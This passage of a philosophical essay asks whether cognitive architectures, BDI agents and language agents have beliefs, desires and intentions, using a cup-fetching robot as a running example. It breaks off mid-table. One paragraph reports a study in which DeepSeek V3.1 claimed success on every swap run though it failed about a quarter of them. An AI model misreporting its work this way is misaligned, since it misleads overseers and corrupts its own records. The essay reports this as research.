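The robot begins with "fetch the cup" in its goal buffer and nothing in its retrieval buffer, which holds facts retrieved from memory. A rule matches this situation and requests the cup's location from declarative memory. When the chunk "the cup is in the kitchen" arrives in the retrieval buffer, a second rule matches both the goal and the fact and sends a command to the motors. The stored fact has no effect on where the robot goes until it is retrieved.

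How long the retrieval takes depends on how active the chunk is. Each chunk has a base-level activation B, which reflects how often and how recently the agent has used it:

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−d)

Here tⱼ is the number of seconds since the *j*th use, and *d* is a decay rate, which modellers usually set at 0.5. The retrieval time is

T = F · e^−A

where A is the chunk's total activation and F is a scaling constant in seconds.

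Suppose the robot has used its memory of the cup's location twice, 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The first use contributes 10^−0.5, or about 0.316, and the second contributes 100^−0.5, or 0.1. The sum is 0.416, and B, its natural logarithm, is about −0.88. If F is 1 second and nothing else adds to the activation, retrieval takes e^0.88, or about 2.4 seconds. If the robot had also used the memory one second ago, the sum would be 1.416, B would be about 0.35, and retrieval would take about 0.7 seconds.

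In 1991, John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how well the past occurrences of an item, such as a word in newspaper headlines, predict whether it will occur again. They found that the odds fall with time and rise with frequency in roughly the way described by the formula for B, which did not come from fitting response times. If the same is true of the facts people need, human memory makes facts available according to how likely they are to be useful. This is an explanation at Marr's computational level because it explains why a memory should work this way.

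When several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility, after adding some random noise. In the 2004 version, a rule's utility was PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, G is the goal's value, and C is the expected cost in time. Later versions instead update a single number after each reward:

U_new = U_old + α(R − U_old)

R is the reward minus the number of seconds since the rule fired, and α is a learning rate, typically 0.2. If a rule has a utility of 4 and fires two seconds before a reward of 10, R is 8 and the new utility is 4 + 0.2 × (8 − 4), or 4.8.

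The old formula kept an estimate of success, which is something like a belief, separate from a value, which is something like the strength of a desire. The new one combines them, so it is impossible to tell from a rule's high utility alone whether the rule nearly always works or occasionally brings a large reward.

### Where the beliefs and desires would be

The two architectures offer fairly natural candidates for most of the states that folk psychology mentions.

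| State | In Soar | In ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in use now | Contents of working memory | Chunk in a buffer, usually the retrieval buffer |
| Belief in store | Semantic memory (facts) and episodic memory (past experiences) | Declarative memory |
| Desire in force now | Goal in working memory | Chunk in the goal buffer |
| Tendency to choose one action over another | Preferences among operators | Utilities of rules |

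Laird lists beliefs among the contents of declarative memory, and goals and intentions among those of working memory. But Soar has no special format for goals, so a structure in working memory is a goal only because of how the agent's rules use it. Laird similarly says that in both architectures, an element's meaning depends on how the agent derives it from perception, how it connects with other elements, and how the agent uses it in reasoning and action. Functionalists would find this familiar, but philosophers who think that content depends on history or surroundings would consider it incomplete.

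ACT-R has a goal buffer, but it holds only the current goal. If a robot is to water the plants next Tuesday, it has to store that aim in declarative memory, in the same form as any other fact. The aim becomes a desire in the functional sense only when a rule moves it into the goal buffer. People also have desires that don't affect them for weeks, and they can forget what they meant to do just as they forget facts.

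The last row of the table is the weakest match, because a desire is for a state of affairs, such as having the cup, whereas utilities and preferences rank actions or rules. Laird also describes a "wall" between the contents of an agent's memories and the numbers attached to them. The agent's rules cannot read or directly change a utility or an activation. The agent can raise an activation by rehearsing a fact and could guess at one by timing a retrieval, but it cannot report its utilities as people report what they want.

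Some beliefs also seem to correspond to no stored item. The robot presumably believes that the cup is not in the bathroom, but its memory need not contain an entry for this, since the robot can infer it from the cup's being in the kitchen. Following Newell, we can say that the belief consists of the kitchen entry together with the processes that would draw the conclusion. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can change the belief about the bathroom without changing something else. The test of rewriting one entry therefore works only for beliefs that the agent stores explicitly.

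Rules are a harder case. A robot with a rule that withdraws "move forward" when something is in front of it behaves as if it believed that solid things block its path. But rules in both architectures match only the contents of working memory, so they cannot match one another. The robot therefore can't use this rule as a premise, for instance to infer that a chair would keep the dog out of the kitchen. Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that states cut off from general inference in this way are not beliefs. By his standard, the robot acts on the information that solid things block its path without believing it. It would believe this only if it also stored it as a fact.

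The boundary between facts and rules moves as an agent gains practice. ACT-R has its own way of turning facts into rules, which is to merge two rules that fire one after the other and drop the retrieval between them. After many trips, the robot might acquire the rule "if the goal is to fetch the cup, go to the kitchen", and could then set off without retrieving where the cup is. If someone told it that the cup was now in the study, the old rule might still fire sometimes, and the robot would go to the kitchen despite having stored the correct belief. People make similar mistakes when they drive to an old address out of habit.

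Early versions of Soar had the opposite problem. They learned only by chunking, so anything the agent learned had to become a rule. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* found that this suited skills but left significant questions about facts and memories of events. Later versions of Soar added separate memories for facts and events.

### The fan effect

Response times provide some of the best evidence that ACT-R's account of stored facts describes something real. In a 1985 experiment, Peter Pirolli and John Anderson had participants learn sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and then tested how quickly they recognised the sentences. Each person and place appeared in either one sentence or three. The participants practised the same sentences for ten days.

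Participants were slower to recognise a sentence if its person and place also appeared in other sentences. Psychologists call this the fan effect because links fan out from a concept to the facts that involve it. Everyone got faster with practice, and eventually participants recognised sentences with many links faster than they had at first recognised those with few. The effect shrank but was still substantial on the tenth day.

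ACT-R explains this by adding a second source of activation. The items someone is currently attending to pass activation to the facts linked to them, and an item with many links passes less along each one:

A = B + Σ Wⱼ(S − ln fanⱼ)

Wⱼ is the attention given to item *j*, fanⱼ is the number of facts linked to it, and S is a constant. Anderson and colleagues give "hippie", "in" and "park" a weight of one third each. If "hippie" and "park" each occur in three sentences instead of one, the activation of the fact falls by ⅔ × ln 3, or about 0.73, and the retrieval itself takes about 2.1 times as long. Practice raises B. Under the approximation that Anderson and colleagues use, a hundred times as much practice cuts the retrieval time to a tenth.

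To compare this with the data, Anderson and colleagues estimated 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and pressing a key, and 890 milliseconds for F. The predicted times correlated with the observed times at 0.986. The correlation does not depend on the two estimates, which only shift and scale the predictions.

I would not put much weight on the correlation alone. People speed up a lot at first and less later, so any model with a similar curve and a constant delay for sentences with more links would correlate well with the data. More importantly, neither the knowledge level nor everyday psychology would lead us to expect that delay. Someone who knows that the hippie was in the park knows it just as well if they also know two other things about the hippie. The delay makes sense if facts are separate items in a store and compete for a limited supply of activation.

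It is less clear that the experiment concerns beliefs. The participants remembered that a sentence was on a list, but they did not believe that any hippie had been in a park. ACT-R claims that ordinary beliefs are in the same store as these memories and so should show the same effect, but this experiment did not establish that.

### The Common Model and the brain

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, had in common. Their Common Model of Cognition has five components: perception, working memory, procedural memory (skills), declarative memory and motor control. Most communication between them passes through working memory. The model has no separate module for planning or language, because it treats these as long sequences of the same basic cycle.

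Andrea Stocco and colleagues, who included the three originators of the Common Model, tested it against brain-imaging data in 2021. They used Human Connectome Project scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. They matched each component of the model to a brain region and translated the model's pathways into predictions about which regions influence which. They then compared it with six rival arrangements, three hierarchies and three with a central hub connected to everything else. The Common Model outperformed all six by a wide margin on every task.

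This is impressive for a model based largely on comparing computer programs. But the model was only shown to do better than six alternatives, and another might do better still. Stocco and colleagues also inferred the influences between regions from recorded activity, without intervening on any region, and a different method of this kind missed a real connection in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. The result also concerns only the brain's large-scale layout, so the brain could send information along all the pathways in the Common Model without storing facts as separate chunks.

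In an imaging study that concerned goals more directly, Jon Fincham and colleagues scanned people solving a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs. To move disk 4 to peg C, someone may first have to move disk 3 to peg B, and before that disk 2 to peg C. Activity in three separate brain regions depended on how many such subgoals a person had to set. Anderson and colleagues took this as a reason to question whether ACT-R should have a single goal structure. A desire could still be a single functional state if several regions held parts of it, as long as those regions worked together to guide the person's actions.

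### Whether such models can fit anything

The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit to data is weak evidence for a theory unless we know what results the theory rules out. A modeller who can adjust decay, noise, thresholds and scaling may be able to match almost any set of response times. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, says that the definition of ACT-R is scattered across many publications, and that details such as the decay rate change from one to another without explanation.

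Some of these numbers are more constrained than they look. Modellers nearly always set *d* at 0.5, the noise in activation is typically about 0.4, and the value of S in the fan experiment came from an earlier study. Anderson and colleagues concede that F and the threshold τ, the activation below which retrieval usually fails, have varied a great deal between models. But they report that the two tend to vary together, with F close to 0.35e^τ. This counts against the worked example of the robot. If F is 1 second, τ should be about 1.05. The retrieval time of 2.4 seconds is calculated correctly, but the theory implies that the robot would retrieve a memory with an activation of −0.88 less than 1% of the time.

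ACT-R's architecture itself also rules out some results. Only one rule can fire at a time, so two tasks that need a rule at the same moment must interfere with each other by up to 50 milliseconds. In a 1997 experiment, people pressed a key to show where something appeared on a screen and named the pitch of a tone aloud. They took 279 and 445 milliseconds to do the tasks separately, and 283 and 456 together. An ACT-R model predicted that the tasks would barely interfere, because hearing the tone takes longer than seeing the position, so the two tasks rarely need a rule at the same moment. Later researchers who varied the timing found some interference, and thought it was most likely 20 to 40 milliseconds when the tasks conflicted most. Finding no interference at all would have been a problem for the theory. However, Anderson and colleagues say they may need to add direct connections between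 modules that bypass the rules, which would weaken the prediction.

Besides setting the numbers, someone who builds an ACT-R or Soar model of a task decides which rules and facts the person starts with, and many ACT-R models include extra modules made for one task. These decisions probably give the modeller more freedom than the numbers do. Cooper and Peebles argued that an architecture limits such decisions but does not determine them. Two models of the same person could use the same decay rate and the same 50-millisecond cycle but contain different beliefs and goals. The fan effect and the two-task experiment therefore support ACT-R's general claims about how people retrieve and use facts. They give much less support to a modeller's claim that someone had a particular belief or goal while solving a particular problem.

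## Agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions

Researchers who model a person in Soar or ACT-R have to guess the person's beliefs and goals, but engineers who build a household robot can program the robot's beliefs and goals themselves. Since the late 1980s many engineers have done so with a design called BDI, for belief, desire and intention, in which the program represents all three explicitly. Beliefs and desires are Davidson's pair, and intentions come from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thought that beliefs and desires alone could not explain how people plan.

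### Why Bratman added intentions

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman treats intentions as commitments that settle what to do. Suppose that at noon the robot wants both to fetch the cup at three o'clock and to charge then. It can have both desires although it can't satisfy both. But if it intends to fetch the cup at three, it would be irrational for it also to intend to charge then.

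The robot might also face two equally good routes to the kitchen. Its beliefs and desires favour neither, but it has to take one. Once it has chosen the route through the hall, it stops considering the other and starts working out how to open the hall door, even though it still doesn't prefer that route.

One could reply that the robot has simply acquired a new belief, that it will go through the hall. David Velleman and Michael Ridge have argued that intentions consist of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, thinks this hardly matters to someone designing an agent, because intentions and mere desires play different parts in the design whatever they are made of. A functionalist can similarly say that if people's intentions have their own functional role, they are a distinct kind of state, even if some combination of beliefs and desires always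 fills that role.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. They argue that because thinking takes time, the world would often change before an agent that tried to work out the best action at every moment had finished. An agent with a plan has less to think about. If the robot intends to bring the cup by three, it needs to work out how to get there, but it can ignore options that would make it late and plan the rest of its afternoon assuming the cup will be delivered.

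Plans help in this way only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them. They should also leave some details undecided, since the robot can't know at noon whether the hall door will be shut at three. But the robot has to decide each detail in time to act on it.

### Filtering options

In Bratman and colleagues' design, a filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. The agent weighs compatible options and ignores incompatible ones, unless a condition chosen by the designer, such as a nearly flat battery, triggers reconsideration.

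| Does the robot reconsider? | What deliberation concludes, or would have concluded | Example on the way to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Change the plan | The battery is nearly flat, so the robot charges first |
| Yes | Keep the plan | The battery is low but will last, so the robot has wasted some time |
| No | Keep the plan | The robot ignores a toy it could tidy away, and saves time |
| No | Change the plan | The robot ignores a closer cup that would have done just as well |

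No designer can avoid all the mistakes in this table. A rule that always predicted what deliberation would conclude would make deliberation unnecessary, as Cariani points out, and a rule that took as long to apply as deliberation would save no time. Bratman and colleagues did not specify the rule's content. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. Such a check could be reading the battery level, but not fully comparing all the ways to spend the afternoon.

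### The loop

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987, was one of the first working systems of this kind. It and its successors run roughly the same loop. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and uses new beliefs and requests to identify things it could do. The options it decides to pursue become its intentions. For each intention, it finds a plan in its library that suits the circumstances and carries out a step. It then drops any intention it has achieved or now believes impossible. During the loop, it may also reconsider intentions it could still carry out.

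Rao and Georgeff (1995) discuss two opposing criticisms of the three attitudes. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needed all three, since beliefs and desires should be enough to determine the best action. Researchers from sociology and distributed AI doubted that three were enough. Rao and Georgeff answer the decision theorists much as Bratman does. If an agent can't work out the best action afresh at every step, it needs a record of what it last decided, which is its intention.

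### One AgentSpeak plan

Anand Rao later designed AgentSpeak, a programming language that distils the PRS approach into a few simple constructs. An AgentSpeak plan for the robot might be:

`+!fetch(X) : location(X, Room) <- !go(Room); pick_up(X); !bring_back(X).`

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of a goal to fetch something. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, a condition that the robot's beliefs must satisfy. The body after the arrow lists what to do. An exclamation mark indicates a goal that needs a further plan, while `pick_up` is an action the robot can perform directly.

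Suppose the robot has stored `location(cup, kitchen)`, but a guest has moved the cup to the study. When the owner asks for the cup, the robot acquires the goal `fetch(cup)`. The interpreter, the program that runs the plans, matches this goal to the plan's trigger, setting X to the cup. It checks the context against the belief store, finds the kitchen entry, and sets Room to the kitchen. The plan becomes an intention. Its first step creates a new goal, going to the kitchen, and the interpreter finds another plan for it.

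| What happens | Stored location of the cup | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| A guest moves the cup while the robot is charging | Kitchen | None |
| The owner asks for the cup | Kitchen | Fetch the cup from the kitchen |
| The robot finds no cup in the kitchen | None | Search for the cup |
| The robot finds the cup in the study | Study | Bring the cup back |

The third row requires a second plan. In Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, the failure of a goal can trigger a plan. Here, that plan deletes the old entry and starts a search. Without it, the robot would give up on the errand and might go back to the kitchen the next time its owner asked.

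AgentSpeak represents beliefs and intentions more clearly than desires. It has no separate list of things the robot would like but has not decided to pursue. A goal arrives as an event, and the robot acts on it only if the interpreter finds a plan for it. Representing Bratman's robot at noon, which wants both to charge and to fetch the cup but has not yet chosen, would take some extra programming.

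### Bold and cautious robots

How often an agent should reconsider its intentions is partly an empirical question. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot and a changeable, unpredictable world built to study such questions. The robot moves around a grid and earns points for filling holes, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare cautious agents, which reconsidered their plans at every opportunity, with bold agents, which finished their current plan first. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time checking plans that were still good. Cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, as long as reconsidering did not take too long. Performance also depended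 on how much information an agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

Made-up numbers for the household robot illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose the kitchen is ten steps from the living room, the study is five steps away in the opposite direction, and deliberating takes as long as one step. The bold robot deliberates once and walks to the kitchen, while the cautious one deliberates before every step. On some trips, the owner calls out after the second step that the cup is now in the study. The cautious robot turns round at once, but the bold one continues to the kitchen, deliberates again, and walks fifteen steps to the study.

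| | Time if the cup stays in the kitchen | Time if the cup moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bold robot | 11 | 27 |
| Cautious robot | 20 | 18 |

If the cup moves on half the trips, both robots average 19. If it moves less often, the bold robot is faster. But if deliberating takes only a quarter as long as a step, the cautious robot is faster once the cup moves on more than about 14% of trips.

For its last eight steps to the kitchen, the bold robot has the cup's correct location stored but is walking away from the cup. Someone watching would reasonably conclude that it had not heard its owner. The stored location has no effect during those steps because the robot is not using it to decide anything.

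### Changing the belief store

The same thing can happen when an engineer tests whether the entry is a cause. If she changes it from "kitchen" to "study" before the owner asks for the cup, the AgentSpeak robot goes to the study, but if she changes it once the plan is under way, the robot still goes to the kitchen, because the interpreter fixed the plan's destination when it checked the context. To redirect the robot then, she has to change the intention or add a plan that makes the robot reconsider when it learns a new location.

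The stored location therefore causes the trip by design, but indirectly, through the intention. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, find the same order in Bratman's theory, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions and intentions directly cause actions. To answer Davidson's question about which reason the robot acted on, the engineer can look up the goal that triggered its current plan.

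McCarthy anticipated part of this test in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He proposed that a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To say what would have happened, we need a model whose parts we can change one at a time. He gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One blames straight knees and the other blames weight on the wrong ski. They can settle the matter by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables.

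McCarthy thought that such separate variables usually exist only in our approximate models of the world. BDI programs are an exception because their programmers store beliefs and intentions as separate items. The engineer's experiment is therefore easy to do, and its result is unsurprising.

### McDermott's warning about names

Calling an entry in a program a belief doesn't make it one, since programmers can name parts of a program anything they like. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers used "wishful mnemonics": they named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, then took the names as evidence that they had succeeded. He suggested that a researcher who has written a procedure called UNDERSTAND try calling it G0034 and see whether anyone still thinks it understands. According to Envisioning's glossary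 entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, the phrase came back into discussions of AI in 2025 and 2026.

We can apply McDermott's test to the robot by replacing `location(cup, kitchen)` with `g17(g4, g9)` throughout the program. The robot still makes the same trips, so the English words did not affect its behavior. Lewis's definitions also leave out the mental words and keep only the pattern of causes and effects that a belief should have.

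Some of that pattern remains after the renaming, including several features we expect of a belief. The robot acquires `g17(g4, g9)` when its camera sees the cup in the kitchen, and loses it after finding the kitchen empty. Any plan can use the entry, so it can affect how the robot fetches the cup, what it says when someone asks where the cup is, and which shelf it dusts carefully. The entry also affects the robot's behavior in the same way whether or not it is true.

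Zuppiroli and colleagues note that PRS and its successor dMARS stored only simple facts about the present state of the world, and could not store statements containing "or" or "if". A robot with this limit could not store the belief that the cup is in either the kitchen or the study. A person who believed this would look in those two rooms and not in the bathroom. A programmer could write a special plan for that situation, but would need to write another for every similar case, whereas the person can combine the belief with whatever else they know.

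### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy thought that we could ascribe beliefs to much simpler machines than this robot. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He admits that nobody needs to talk this way to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke.

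John Searle, a critic of claims that computers think, recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the same three beliefs in reply. In the passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls this his favourite example of the exaggerated claims people make for computers.

McCarthy set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as new information arrives, and make the machine's behaviour fairly rational given its goals. There should also be no more of them than are needed to explain what the machine does, so we would ascribe none to a stone.

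McCarthy also talked this way about the heating in his own house. When his upstairs rooms were too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. A plumber found that neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to shut off the water, but the valve was stuck. Talking of false beliefs and failed attempts let McCarthy state the possible faults without describing how each device measured temperature. He adds that the beliefs we ascribe vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms inside them do, a small-scale version of the argument from multiple realisation.

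This is a good defence of the practice, but it doesn't show that the thermostat's state is a belief in the functionalist's sense. If we warm the sensor with a lamp, the heat goes off although the room is cold, so the state can pass the intervention test and even be wrong about the room. But "the room is too cold" always turns the heat on, whereas the effect of the robot's entry for the cup depends on the robot's goals. This dependence on goals made beliefs so hard for behaviourists to define, and it makes the robot's entry a much better candidate for a belief than anything in the thermostat. McCarthy might not object, since he expected the mental qualities of machines to be few and to differ from one machine to another.

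### Commonsense reasoning, language models and ontologies

AgentSpeak formalises the way people ordinarily reason about what to do. Unlike ACT-R, it is not meant to predict human timing or error, so the fact that it never forgets an errand is not evidence against it.

Bratman's theory is also partly about how people ought to reason. According to a review of his essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks rationality requires people to keep their plans consistent and to fill in the details in time. People often fail to do this, but an engineer can build a robot that does it reliably.

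More recently, researchers have tried to make the contents of BDI agents easier for other programs to use. Zuppiroli and colleagues developed an ontology, a formal vocabulary that specifies kinds of things and the relations between them. They began with 18 questions about an agent that one should be able to answer using the ontology. These include which beliefs led to a certain desire, which desire an intention serves, and when a mental state began and ended.

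The researchers gave the ontology to language models to see whether it helped the models describe mental states coherently and notice contradictions. They also connected it to SEMAS, a platform that runs BDI agents. The ontology's data come as triples such as "cup, is in, kitchen". SEMAS turns these into an agent's beliefs, reasons with them, and turns the results back into triples that other programs can read.

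The difference between these two uses affects whether a stored item is a cause. A language model given the ontology might write that the robot believes the cup is in the kitchen and intends to fetch it. Even if that description were accurate, editing it could redirect the robot only if some program read it and acted on it. In SEMAS, the agent reasons from beliefs it gets from the triples, so changing a triple before the agent reads it can change what the agent does. An answer to "which desire does this intention serve?" gives the robot's reason for acting only if the recorded desire is the one that led to the intention. If another program filled in the answer afterwards because it looked plausible, the answer would only describe what would have made the trip reasonable.

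## Language agents compared with cognitive architectures

Early BDI systems could not store an either-or belief, such as that the cup is in the kitchen or the study, and their programmers had to write a plan for every kind of situation. A language agent can store any English sentence in its memory, and it runs a language model in a loop to choose how to act on what it has stored, so it doesn't need a prewritten plan for each kind of situation. But an engineer could look up which stored item led to an action in a BDI program, and she can't do that with a language agent.

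### A language agent on the robot's errand

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built an agent of this kind for a simulated robot that moves a mug and other objects around a small home. The language model never controls a motor directly. It writes the name of a tool, such as Move-To or Grab, and ordinary code carries out the movement and returns a line of text. When the household robot's owner asks for a cup, the loop might go as follows:

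1. The control code sends the model the request and a description of the tools.
2. The model calls Search-Memory. The code finds the stored report closest in meaning to the request, which records that the cup was on the kitchen table, and adds it to the model's text.
3. The model writes a plan on a scratchpad.
4. It calls Move-To with "kitchen". The code finds a path, drives the robot there and reports its arrival.
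5. It calls Look-Around, gets a list of nearby objects, and calls Grab for the cup. If the cup isn't there, Grab reports a failure and the model can try another room.
6. After delivering the cup, the model calls End-Task and writes a report on what it did and whether it succeeded. The code saves the report for later searches.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the code has to supply the relevant text each time. No part of the agent updates a map when the robot moves something. After the robot carries the cup to the living room, the text contains both the old report of the cup on the kitchen table and the new line placing it in the living room, and the model has to infer which is still true.

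Shaji and colleagues tested four models from 2025. Three of them put a mug, a box and a cube away in a cupboard in every run, and the fourth did so in 80% of runs. Swapping the mug and the cube was harder, because the robot has to put one of them down elsewhere first. Success rates on the swap ranged from 44% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had only 16 runs.

DeepSeek V3.1 failed at the swap about a quarter of the time but reported success every time. Since the code saves each report with the model's own verdict, the robot can later retrieve a record of a success that never happened. Such a record looks like a false belief, but its effect on what the robot does is less clear. Putting up to three reports in memory had no consistent effect on success, although it generally reduced the number of tool calls.

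### CoALA and its counterparts in Soar and ACT-R

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed CoALA, a general scheme for describing language agents. It starts from an analogy between language models and production rules, which originally rewrote strings of symbols, for example turning XYZ into XWZ. A language model also takes a string and extends it, but it assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. If a model resembles a large set of probabilistic rules, the methods that architectures like Soar use to control their rules might also help control a model.

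In CoALA, working memory holds whatever the agent is using now, including observations, goals and retrieved facts. The code builds each prompt from a selection of this material. The agent also has up to three long-term memories: episodic memory for past experiences, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for how to do things. Procedural memory includes both the agent's code and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

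A language agent's external actions affect the world, while its internal actions affect its memory. The three kinds of internal action are retrieval, which copies something from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the language model to add new text to working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose possible external or learning actions, evaluate them and select one, which it then carries out.

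| CoALA | In the robot | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The request, recent observations, the plan | Working memory | Buffers |
| Episodic memory | Reports of past errands | Episodic memory | Declarative memory |
| Semantic memory | "The owner's cup is blue" | Semantic memory | Declarative memory |
| Procedural memory | Model weights and control code | Production rules | Production rules |
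| Retrieval | Searching past reports | Retrieval into working memory | Request that fills the retrieval buffer |
| Reasoning | Writing a plan | Elaboration rules and substates | A series of rule firings |
| Learning | Saving a report | Chunking, storing facts and events | Changes in activation and utility, merging of rules |
| External action | Moving, grabbing | Motor commands | Motor commands |
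| Decision cycle | Propose, evaluate, select, execute | Propose, compare, select, apply | Match rules, fire the one with the highest utility |

The counterparts have similar purposes but often work differently. ACT-R retrieves facts according to their activation, whereas the kitchen robot in Shaji and colleagues' experiment retrieves the reports closest in meaning to its query. Soar creates a substate when a tie occurs, but ties never arise in many language agents because the model proposes only one action. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, is an exception. It scores each of 551 fixed skills, such as "find the apple", by combining the language model's judgement with learned values.

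The model's weights fit the scheme awkwardly. A robot with an empty memory would probably still look for a cup in the kitchen first, because the model learned from text in which cups are often in kitchens. Soar would store that generalisation in semantic memory, where an engineer could find and delete it. CoALA classifies it as procedural memory, along with everything else in the weights, although it seems to be a fact rather than a skill.

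### The review of July 2026

Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight families of general software for building agents (such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK) and 42 systems that each implement a particular mechanism. For each match, they looked beyond similarity of purpose and asked what information the mechanism uses, what triggers it and what it then changes. They rated the type of correspondence separately from its depth.

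There are four types of correspondence between modern systems and older architectures. In E1, the modern paper names the older architecture as its source. In E2, the modern system has a similar structure of states and control, but the paper does not name the older architecture as its source. In E3, the modern system solves the same problem with a different internal organisation. In E4, the two only have a similar layout, and there is no evidence that one influenced the other.

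The depth scale is easiest to follow with a single example, the robot's intention to fetch the cup:

| Depth | What the modern system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The manual mentions "intentions" |
| D1 | An operation one can call | There is a "set intention" command |
| D2 | An explicit stored state | A file contains "intends to fetch the cup" |
| D3 | A trigger that makes the state control what happens | The stored intention keeps the robot from starting other errands until it delivers the cup |
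| D4 | Experience changes the control | The robot learns when to reconsider its intentions |

The step from D2 to D3 matters most for whether an agent's stored intentions are causes. Fan and Lan think systems often fail to reach D3 because nothing gives the stored item authority over later actions. An intention at D2 may be stored without any program reading it.

For nine of the ten architectures, some modern system reached D3 or D4 for at least one mechanism. The exception was Hearsay-II, in which specialised programs contribute to a shared partial solution. Fan and Lan found that what modern agents mostly lack are certain combinations of mechanisms:

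- A memory in which activation, retrieval time and usefulness for later action all work together, as they do in ACT-R.
- Soar's way of handling failure, in which a specific type of impasse opens a protected substate and the solution becomes a new rule.
- A small shared workspace in which items compete for space, the winner goes to every other part of the agent, and the results affect which items get in later.
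- Intentions that last until there is a definite reason to reconsider, together with the authority to change methods without changing the goal.
- A single estimate of uncertainty that follows a decision through every stage, and determines how much computation to spend, when to interrupt and when to stop.

They dropped a sixth candidate, about how agents choose, check and repair their skills, after finding that a system called GraSP already did all of this.

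The ratings come from a single coder, and Fan and Lan call them provisional. They prepared material so that a second author could rate every D3 and D4 claim independently, but they don't report that this was done. They kept no count of their search results, so nobody can tell how many relevant systems they missed. They count a combination as missing if none of the systems they reviewed has it. Each depth score describes the most advanced example they found, which may be far from typical. Fan and Lan don't claim that adding the missing combinations would improve an agent, and they propose experiments to test whether it would.

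### Borrowing a design and modelling a mind

In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) suggest using cognitive scientists' models as templates for agents that combine several language models. Each template specifies a set of modules and where each module's output goes. Designers of such agents face a huge number of possible arrangements and seldom have the data to test many of them, whereas cognitive scientists have already worked out how to divide many tasks into steps.

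One of their examples is the Modular Agentic Planner, whose modules break down a task, propose actions, watch for errors, predict results, evaluate them and coordinate the rest. Its designers based this division of labour on theories of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. The planner does well on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle used in Fincham's brain-imaging study.

This success supports the design but is weak evidence about the prefrontal cortex. Showing that a borrowed design is useful requires comparing it with simpler agents that use the same language model, tools and budget, and removing its modules one at a time to see which help. Anyone who claims that the planner works as people do needs human data, as ACT-R's developers did. The planner would have to make the same mistakes as people on the puzzle and slow down at the same points, preferably on new versions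 of the puzzle as well.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should look for one best design instead of collecting templates. They reply that no single strategy is best for every possible problem, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. This reply is weak because the theorem covers all mathematically possible problems, while people build agents for a tiny and rather similar selection of them. A more serious difficulty is that language models may stop needing the templates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that newer reasoning models can often divide a task into parts unaided, and that many methods for explicitly dividing tasks were developed before these models.

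### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

A language agent could have beliefs and desires without working the way people do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that most leading theories imply that some existing agents already have them. Their main example is the agents in *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which live in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent keeps a "memory stream" of English sentences about what it has observed, concluded and planned.

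Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a language agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence such as "You desire that…". One agent's initial description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans. It would be hard to explain these conversations without mentioning the party.

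They then go through the main theories:

| Theory | What a belief or desire requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, and to form other mental states, in the right ways | Yes |
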